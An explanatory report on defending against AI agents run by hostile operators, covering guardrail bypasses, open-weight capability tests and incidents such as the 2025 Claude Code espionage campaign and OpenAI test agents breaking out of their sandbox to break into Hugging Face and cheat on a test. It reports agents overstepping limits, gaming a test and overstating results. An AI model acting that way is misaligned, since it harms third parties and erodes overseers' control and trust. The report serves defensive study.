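# Defending against a hostile operator's AI when the defender cannot control the model, its guardrails or its instructions

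## What does it mean to face an AI that someone else controls?

AI systems can now break into computer networks, write convincing messages to fraud victims and run social media accounts that pose as real people, often with little human help. The companies that build these systems train them to refuse such work, and many also monitor how customers use them. A hostile operator is a person or organisation that runs an AI system to harm someone else, and it picks the model, writes its instructions, connects its tools and decides how many copies to run. The target controls none of this, so it cannot count on the AI refusing to attack. Most of what researchers and security agencies know about defence in this position comes from computer intrusion.

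### Developer, operator and defender

The developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains the model. The operator deploys it, and is usually harmless, such as a bank that runs a customer service assistant. A hostile operator has the same controls as the bank. The defender is the person or organisation under attack, and controls only their own systems and data.

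*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), a paper on authorised security testing by AI, similarly distinguishes the operator who authorises a test, the AI that carries it out, and the target being tested. The paper treats the operator as honest and the target as a possible enemy, the reverse of the situation here, but its description of what a target can do still applies. The target can serve the AI any content, watch what the AI does to it, and try to steer the AI elsewhere. None of these actions gives the target control over the model or its instructions. A defender can influence the attacking AI only through what it finds on the defender's systems, and can observe it only through the traces it leaves there.

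### Models, harnesses and agents

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine what it produces. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and stopping after it answers one prompt. The model can produce a request to run a command, but other software has to run it.

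The harness is the software around a model. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as the environment that lets the model use outside tools, remember earlier interactions and carry out multi-step tasks. A model and a harness together make an agent.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", where LLM means large language model. *Flowsh* (2026), a paper on a safer command line for agents, sets out the simplest form of this loop. The harness sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. Suppose an operator instructs an agent that already has access to one office computer to find a company's customer records. The model first requests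 a list of files. The harness fetches the list, and the model then requests the contents of a settings file, which names a database server. The agent tries to connect, but the server refuses the connection. The harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the model's next reply proposes another route.

This design makes failed attempts useful to the attacker, because each one adds information to the conversation. The programmer Simon Willison calls coding agents "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems", because an agent with a clear goal and tools that let it keep trying can often find a solution. An intrusion usually has a clear goal too.

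The harness is also where an operator would put limits. Anthropic recommends precautions such as pauses for human review and a maximum number of rounds, but a hostile operator can leave these out. Some harnesses accept any model, so an operator who loses access to one model can switch to another. An agent can also call other agents to handle parts of a job, each running its own loop.

### Hosted and open-weight models

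How much the operator controls depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider, which is often the developer. Users send and receive text but never hold the weights. The provider can inspect or block their requests, ban their accounts, or change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, classifies Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as hosted, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight.

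The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it to stay the same. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their studies.

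A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but nobody could reliably stop people from using existing copies.

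Both commercial and open-source models matter to a defender. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term. It judged that most other groups would almost certainly focus on using or repurposing commercial and open-source models.

Guardrails are measures that make an AI refuse or block harmful work. Developers can train the model, using examples and human feedback, to decline harmful requests. They can also add filters that screen its inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use, and set rules about who may have an account. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, proposes using both layers so that one can catch what the other misses.

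With a hosted model, the provider runs the outer layer, and the operator cannot access the weights that hold the trained refusals. A hostile operator therefore has to trick the model or hide the purpose of the work. With an open-weight model, the outer layer exists only if the operator installs it. The trained refusals are there at first, but the operator has the weights and can retrain the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at most make removing them laborious.

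The table sets out who controls what before an attack succeeds.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Operator, who has a copy and can change it |
| Guardrails | Developer and provider | Operator, who can keep or remove them |
| Instructions | Operator, though the provider can inspect them | Operator |
| Tools | Operator | Operator |
| Number of copies | Operator, within the provider's usage limits | Operator, within the computing power they can get |
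| Target's systems | Defender | Defender |
| Target's data | Defender | Defender |

The defender has the same two rows in either case. An intruder also takes over part of those rows, so much of defence is limiting how large that part becomes.

### Two neighbouring problems

Much AI safety research is about making one's own AI safe. Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from misuse, where a user instructs it to cause harm. In their account, the adversary is the AI in misalignment and the user in misuse. An attack by a hostile operator is misuse, and the defender is its target.

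A defender facing an AI that someone else controls cannot use most of the usual remedies. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse consists largely of steps a developer takes, such as guarding the weights against theft, training the model to refuse, monitoring customers and restricting access to people it has vetted. The exception is "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure, so that bad actors who obtain dangerous capabilities still cannot cause severe harm. Nearly all of a defender's own options fall under this item.

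Better-behaved AI does not necessarily help the target either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which is about future systems far more capable than today's, argues that the techniques that make an AI follow human instructions also make misuse possible. This seems to apply to present agents too, since an agent that ignored its instructions half the time would be a poor tool for an intruder.

The other neighbouring problem is protecting one's own AI from manipulation, above all from prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV ordering the recruiter's AI to approve the application. David C traces the weakness to how a language model processes text. It receives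 a single stream and predicts what comes next, without the separation between commands and data that a database can keep. He therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and he advises them to restrict what an AI can do after someone has fooled it. Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026), a security engineer, describes current best practice similarly, saying that developers should assume a model will misbehave once it has read outside material and should limit the damage it can do.

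Work on this problem assumes an honest operator. *Flowsh* assumes that the agent's model, instructions and tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the adversary tampers with the data the tools return. When the operator is hostile, the instructions are malicious from the start, and the outside material that might mislead the agent belongs to the defender. The attacker's agent also has the weakness David C describes, so a defender may be able to exploit it.

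### The planning assumption

In the remaining case, the AI works as its operator intends, and the operator intends harm. The defender usually cannot see how the operator has set it up. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructed an AI agent's intrusion into the company's systems, but staff still could not tell whether the agent used a hosted or an open-weight model. The intrusion was later traced to an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. A defender can hardly plan around the type of model if even an investigation may not identify it.

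It is safer to assume that the attacking AI will try anything it is technically able to do. The security company Forescout gives similar advice under the name "Assume Autonomy". Its *When a frontier AI model breaks the law, who is accountable?* discusses tests in which AI models reached the real internet because their instructions described a boundary that the infrastructure did not enforce. It advises organisations to expect that an autonomous system may take any path its environment leaves open, and to build the environment so that people can constrain, observe, stop and reverse what the system does. Forescout had well-meaning operators in mind, but the advice matters more against a hostile one, whose instructions may contain no boundary.

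This is an assumption about what the agent is willing to do, and its abilities are still limited. An agent prepared to try every account on a network still needs a password, a permission or a flaw to get into one. Some of those flaws will be unknown to the defender. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. If an intruder had found and used it first, it would have been a zero-day, which is a software flaw that someone exploits before its maker knows of it or has a fix. So "technically able" has to cover some routes that the defender has never heard of, but not every route. "Attackers aren't omnipotent," said Chichester of the NCSC, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*.

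The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Some attacking agents will refuse part of their task, and some providers will catch a hostile customer in time, but a defender should not need either to happen. Any proposed defence should still work against an AI that never refuses. Some proposed defences fail this test. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses traps that stop an attacking agent by setting off its guardrails. He notes that they work only on agents that have guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without any.

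Several kinds of defence pass the test:

- Defenders can fix flaws before an attacker finds them. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre suggests, in NCSC NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, that organisations use AI to check their own code. Retiring old systems and taking unneeded ones offline also leaves fewer flaws to find.
- Barriers can make an action impossible without a particular secret or permission. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each account only the access its job requires, and using passwords and keys that soon expire.
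- Detection and containment allow a defender to notice an intruder and cut it off, whatever the intruder was willing to do. Plans for responding to an intrusion are among the more mature measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also finds little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI.
- Deception uses the defender's control over what the agent reads. A canary is a decoy file, credential or resource that raises an alert when someone touches it, such as a file of fake passwords that no employee has any reason to open.
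- Defenders can run capable AI of their own. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, includes strengthening systems and detecting threats among its uses.
- Other parties can cut off what the operator depends on, such as accounts with AI providers, rented servers and ways of moving money. The target can rarely do this alone, and usually has to report the attack to a company or a police force that can.

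## Why can a defender not rely on the safety measures in AI models?

A model's guardrails restrict only that model's users. A hostile operator blocked by them can reword the request, use another account or switch to another model. The target's protection therefore depends on the least restricted model the operator can obtain and on how good that model is at attacking.

### Ways around the restrictions

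The most dependable way for an attacker to avoid a model's safety measures is to download an open-weight model and run it on private hardware, where no provider sees the requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove the trained refusals. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that this costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The hardware is likely to cost more. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, estimates that an attacker could run the previous version, GLM-5.2, on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips.

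Some models refuse so little that an operator hardly needs to change them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers gave the model 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's guardrails. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, meaning working code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

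Security researchers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, so an operator can request one without mentioning a victim. A model that refuses only when a request shows a malicious purpose will stop only the operators who reveal one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, perhaps because the tasks showed no malicious purpose.

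An operator can also misuse a hosted model by hiding what the work is for. The provider's filters look for dangerous requests but have to let ordinary security work through. Anthropic lists the harms that the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model aim to prevent, and others that they do not cover. Jailbreaks can also get past a model's safety measures. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Providers can at least fix their hosted models when they learn of a jailbreak.

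An operator can get past the checks on who may use a model by stealing a legitimate customer's account or access key. The provider's filters still apply, but its records show the customer's name, and a ban affects the customer first. The theft is worse if the customer has access to a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted, as Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. A thief using such an organisation's account would also get the model without those safeguards. If someone stole a model's weights, the provider would have no more control over that copy than if it had published them.

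### How good are the models an operator can download?

Private copies would matter less if downloadable models were poor at hacking. In July 2026 AISI published its first public measurement of how far downloadable models trail the best closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the downloadable models most likely to lead in hacking when they were released.

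One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge.
- 25 suited an apprentice with one to three years in the field.
- 19 suited a practitioner with three to ten years.
- 8 suited an expert with more than ten years.

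Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

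The other part used cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build for practice attacks. AISI gives detailed results for one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four sections of a company network. The attacker must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than it and was never among the leading models in hacking.

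AISI concludes that the open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An operator who runs a model privately pays for computing power instead of the advertised price, so the cost could differ.

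A real company would be a harder target than the range, which has no active defenders or security software. Agents also aren't penalized for setting off alerts, and every attempt starts with access to the network. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the results from the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. However, AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, whereas a hostile operator has good reason to do so.

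CAISI used different tests and likewise placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, though still well behind the leading models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage toward taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the credit, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models without the outer filters that public users face, but a hostile operator often has to choose between a stronger model with filters and a weaker one without them. The scores therefore overstate what the operator gives up by choosing the weaker model.

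The next Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, narrowed the gap with the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. However, it failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of them on average.

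### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI had warned that its July result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, provided part of the answer. Z.ai judged the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. It used that time to give selected security partners access in controlled environments and to work on the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it would have no control over how people modified or used the model.

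Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai achieved this by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new model or changing the design. It adds that Z.ai wanted to improve the finding of flaws and did not intend so large a gain in exploiting them. Others who hold an open-weight model's weights can also train it further, though few have Z.ai's resources, so a test on release day does not show the most the model will ever do.

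According to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is well behind at turning them into attacks. Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

GLM-5.3 did almost as well as the older Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic ran both models on the 41 ExploitBench flaws and counted only complete exploits. Vonk reports 50 successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

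*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells models that compete with GLM-5.3.

Outside testers found that GLM-5.3 was a step up but had clear limits. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) calls this the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the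 best closed models. Epoch combines tests differently from AISI, so its figure does not mean that the gap has widened since July.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the writer Nathan Lambert pointed out in early October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Some observers think the alarm is excessive, and the lack of a publicly known attack does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But it is weak evidence that attackers were not using the model, because a private copy leaves no records with a provider.

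Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed hacking-related material from the text the model learned from and from the practice tasks used in later training, while trying to preserve general coding skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking.

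On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because attacking software takes much of the same skill as writing it. An operator could also get some of the lost skill from another model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

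*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, they could reach that level in the first half of 2027.

### Copies survive a recall

Attack tools can stay in use after a recall, just as open-weight models do. A recent example is CyberStrikeAI, an open-source harness for testing network security. The Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired it in September 2026. The tool's page told users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test, but attackers used it to automate intrusions. In November ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version and removed it from GitHub, the main code-sharing site.

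By then users had made more than 1,300 forks, which are copies of a project that other people can keep and develop. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) notes that some forks were still online after the withdrawal. ThreatBook warned users to be suspicious of them. The withdrawal may slow newcomers down, and the remaining copies will get no more improvements from ThreatBook, but attackers who already have the tool can keep using it. Attackers also have alternatives. Shortly before the withdrawal, Italian and Swiss authorities had warned about automated attacks that used CyberStrikeAI and several similar tools.

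On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered a suspension of access to Anthropic's hosted models, even for the company's own non-citizen employees, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Anthropic later made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and no such order could have cut off access to copies that people had downloaded.

### What the safeguards do achieve

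Refusals and filters stop people who ask openly and give up easily, and the strictest can do more. The Next Web reports that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. A determined operator will switch to another model, but usually a weaker one. When the two institutes tested the open-weight Kimi K3, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best publicly released closed models managed six or seven. Good guardrails on the strongest models therefore somewhat reduce a hostile operator's chance of success, at least until open-weight models catch up. Open-weight models partly make up for this because they are cheaper, so the operator can afford more attempts.

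Monitoring deters attackers because it can expose them. Saxe argues that attackers who used the leading hosted models had to hide their purpose from a provider that could read everything they sent, and risked having it revealed afterwards. He thinks this helped to limit criminal use of agents in the months before GLM-5.2 appeared, but he has not measured the effect, since nobody can count the attacks that monitoring deterred. A provider can also ban the people it catches, though they may return under another name. None of this affects an operator who runs a model privately, and attackers showed interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes forum posts in which hackers discussed how to get around its limits.

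A staged release gives defenders a head start, but it only delays a determined operator. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at first, at the US government's request. By Fasano and colleagues' count, five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and their report on GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own two-week delay gave its partners time to test the model, but it was probably too short for most organisations to repair what they found.

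AISI calls this interval "preparation time". If defenders repair a flaw during it and users install the fix, a later model cannot exploit that flaw on those systems, regardless of who runs the model or what it would refuse to do. Once the weights are released, every operator who can run the model can use it against any flaw that remains.

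## What have attacks run by AI agents looked like so far?

In November 2025, Anthropic released the first public report of break-ins that AI agents carried out mostly by themselves. Earlier that year, the company had described an attacker who used Claude during intrusions, but people directed that work throughout. People have generally done less in the cases since November, and in one case nobody intended an attack.

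### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

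The group had built a harness around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the harness split the job into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task alone looked like routine security work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. These two tricks got the campaign past Claude's trained refusals, although the sustained activity eventually exposed it.

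Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits and tested stolen passwords, keys and other credentials. It also sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and using it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and analysing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to keep.

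People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided what to take. They also had to check Claude's work because it often overstated its results, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic saw these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

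The damage is hard to judge because Anthropic does not name the victims or say how much the group took. Claude extracted login details, system settings and sensitive operational data, and the group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations, which it could do because Claude is a hosted model.

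### Credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026 an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for stealing credentials from others. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced the operation, and Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described it that September in its series *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

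The attacker needed little equipment. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) lists an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions for agents and text files that served as playbooks. The agents scanned for weak systems, collected thousands of credentials, fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator stepping in. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses. Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider names the model.

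CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in six hours, while SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker stole the credentials in that time. On either account, an attacker who started in the evening could have had the operation running before the victim's staff came to work.

Google thought the operation was important because of its speed and independence, since the techniques were familiar. It cautioned in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. In this operation, the attacker had broken into the cloud infrastructure before setting up the agents. Google separately found an exposed server running an agent-based platform called Recon, which could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

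### The Hugging Face intrusion

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its own models could hack, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, so there was no hostile operator. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

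Hugging Face was nevertheless in the same position as the target of a hostile operator. It could not control how the agents were set up, and it could not rely on them to refuse, because OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out the filters its products use to restrict hacking. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards, played a smaller part.

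Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared server inside OpenAI that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited flaws in this server to get onto the internet. They also left notes for one another on the server, so an agent in one test could learn what an agent in another had found.

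OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets when they processed it. Later that day the agents used a second flaw in the same data pipeline to run their own commands. Hugging Face processes files from strangers as part of its service, so it could not simply stop accepting them.

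Once inside, the agents spread quickly. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of linked servers. They controlled the servers indirectly. A small program on each server collected commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and left the results there. By the end, OpenAI reports, the agents had:

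- run code on 41 servers and gained full control of at least one
- downloaded four private code repositories
- taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and VPN, the private network that gives staff remote access.

The agents used the VPN credentials to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass protections on the company's code. On 13 July they altered one private repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never reached the live service.

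Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, though together they gradually opened a path. Hugging Face's initial count was more than 17,000 logged events, from what it described as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Permissions blocked some of the actions. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read secrets from the wider cluster, but the system denied it access.

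The agents did less known damage than their access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that they had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with public models or datasets. It had to close the flaws, rebuild servers and replace credentials. The agents also used four accounts belonging to other people on four outside services, with one account serving as a relay and another storing data. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI worked out, on 20 July, that its own models were responsible.

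The agents gained nothing from the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the hidden text they needed. They had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI's version also checked how they had found the text. In reasoning that OpenAI published, at least one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but put solving the task first.

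The case shows what a determined operator with a leading model could do, but few operators had such a model in July 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, and that open-weight models were not yet that skilled. OpenAI also used a lot of computing power on the test. Both limits may be temporary. GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on one exploit test only weeks later, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match its own soon. An operator trying to harm Hugging Face could have done much more with the same access, since these agents were only looking for test answers.

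### Ready-made tools and attacks on governments

Attackers can also use a harness that someone else built. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source harness made for security testing. Attackers had used it since at least August 2026 against government bodies and against organisations in finance, technology, defence, healthcare and energy. ARTEX and similar tools, such as CyberStrikeAI, can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on how the target responds. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent intrusions with such tools as highly automated.

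Google has seen both profit-seeking criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experiment with these harnesses. Some Chinese groups are also building their own:

- Cybersecurity Dive reports that one group with a history of targeting governments built a system that automates breaking in and the work that follows. It used a tool for switching between models to query Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex.
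- Another group used Gemini to design an agent for the early stages of an intrusion. SiliconANGLE reports that it got no further than trying to build the agent, and that Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.
- Google also suspects a third group, which it calls UNC6508, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This kept its prompts away from the monitoring of commercial providers.

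These findings make it plausible that Chinese state-linked groups are using autonomous tools against governments, but do not prove it. Anyone can download ARTEX, so the attackers who used it on government bodies may have had no link to China. And a group that has targeted governments before may have built its new system for other victims.

### exploit_agent

In the November 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google reported the first case in which it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human in the loop. The system's makers called it exploit_agent, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

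The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed to the internet. It held a multi-agent harness, data stolen from victims, and tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. Some scripts removed rival attackers' tools from the same sites. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and one described the project as a pilot. Markovic reports that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The comments suggest that the attackers spoke Russian, but they do not show that the attackers worked for the Russian state.

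exploit_agent starts from repairs that software makers publish. When the maker of a popular web application announces a fix, the system compares the code before and after, works out which flaw the maker repaired, writes an exploit and runs it. Any site that has not yet installed the fix is at risk. People still had to build the system, connect it to models and set it running, but they did not have to approve each attack as the operators of the 2025 campaign did.

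The harness was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally, so a ban by one provider would not have stopped it. The stolen data shows that the attackers had some success, but not how many of the break-ins exploit_agent carried out, since the server also held more conventional attack tools.

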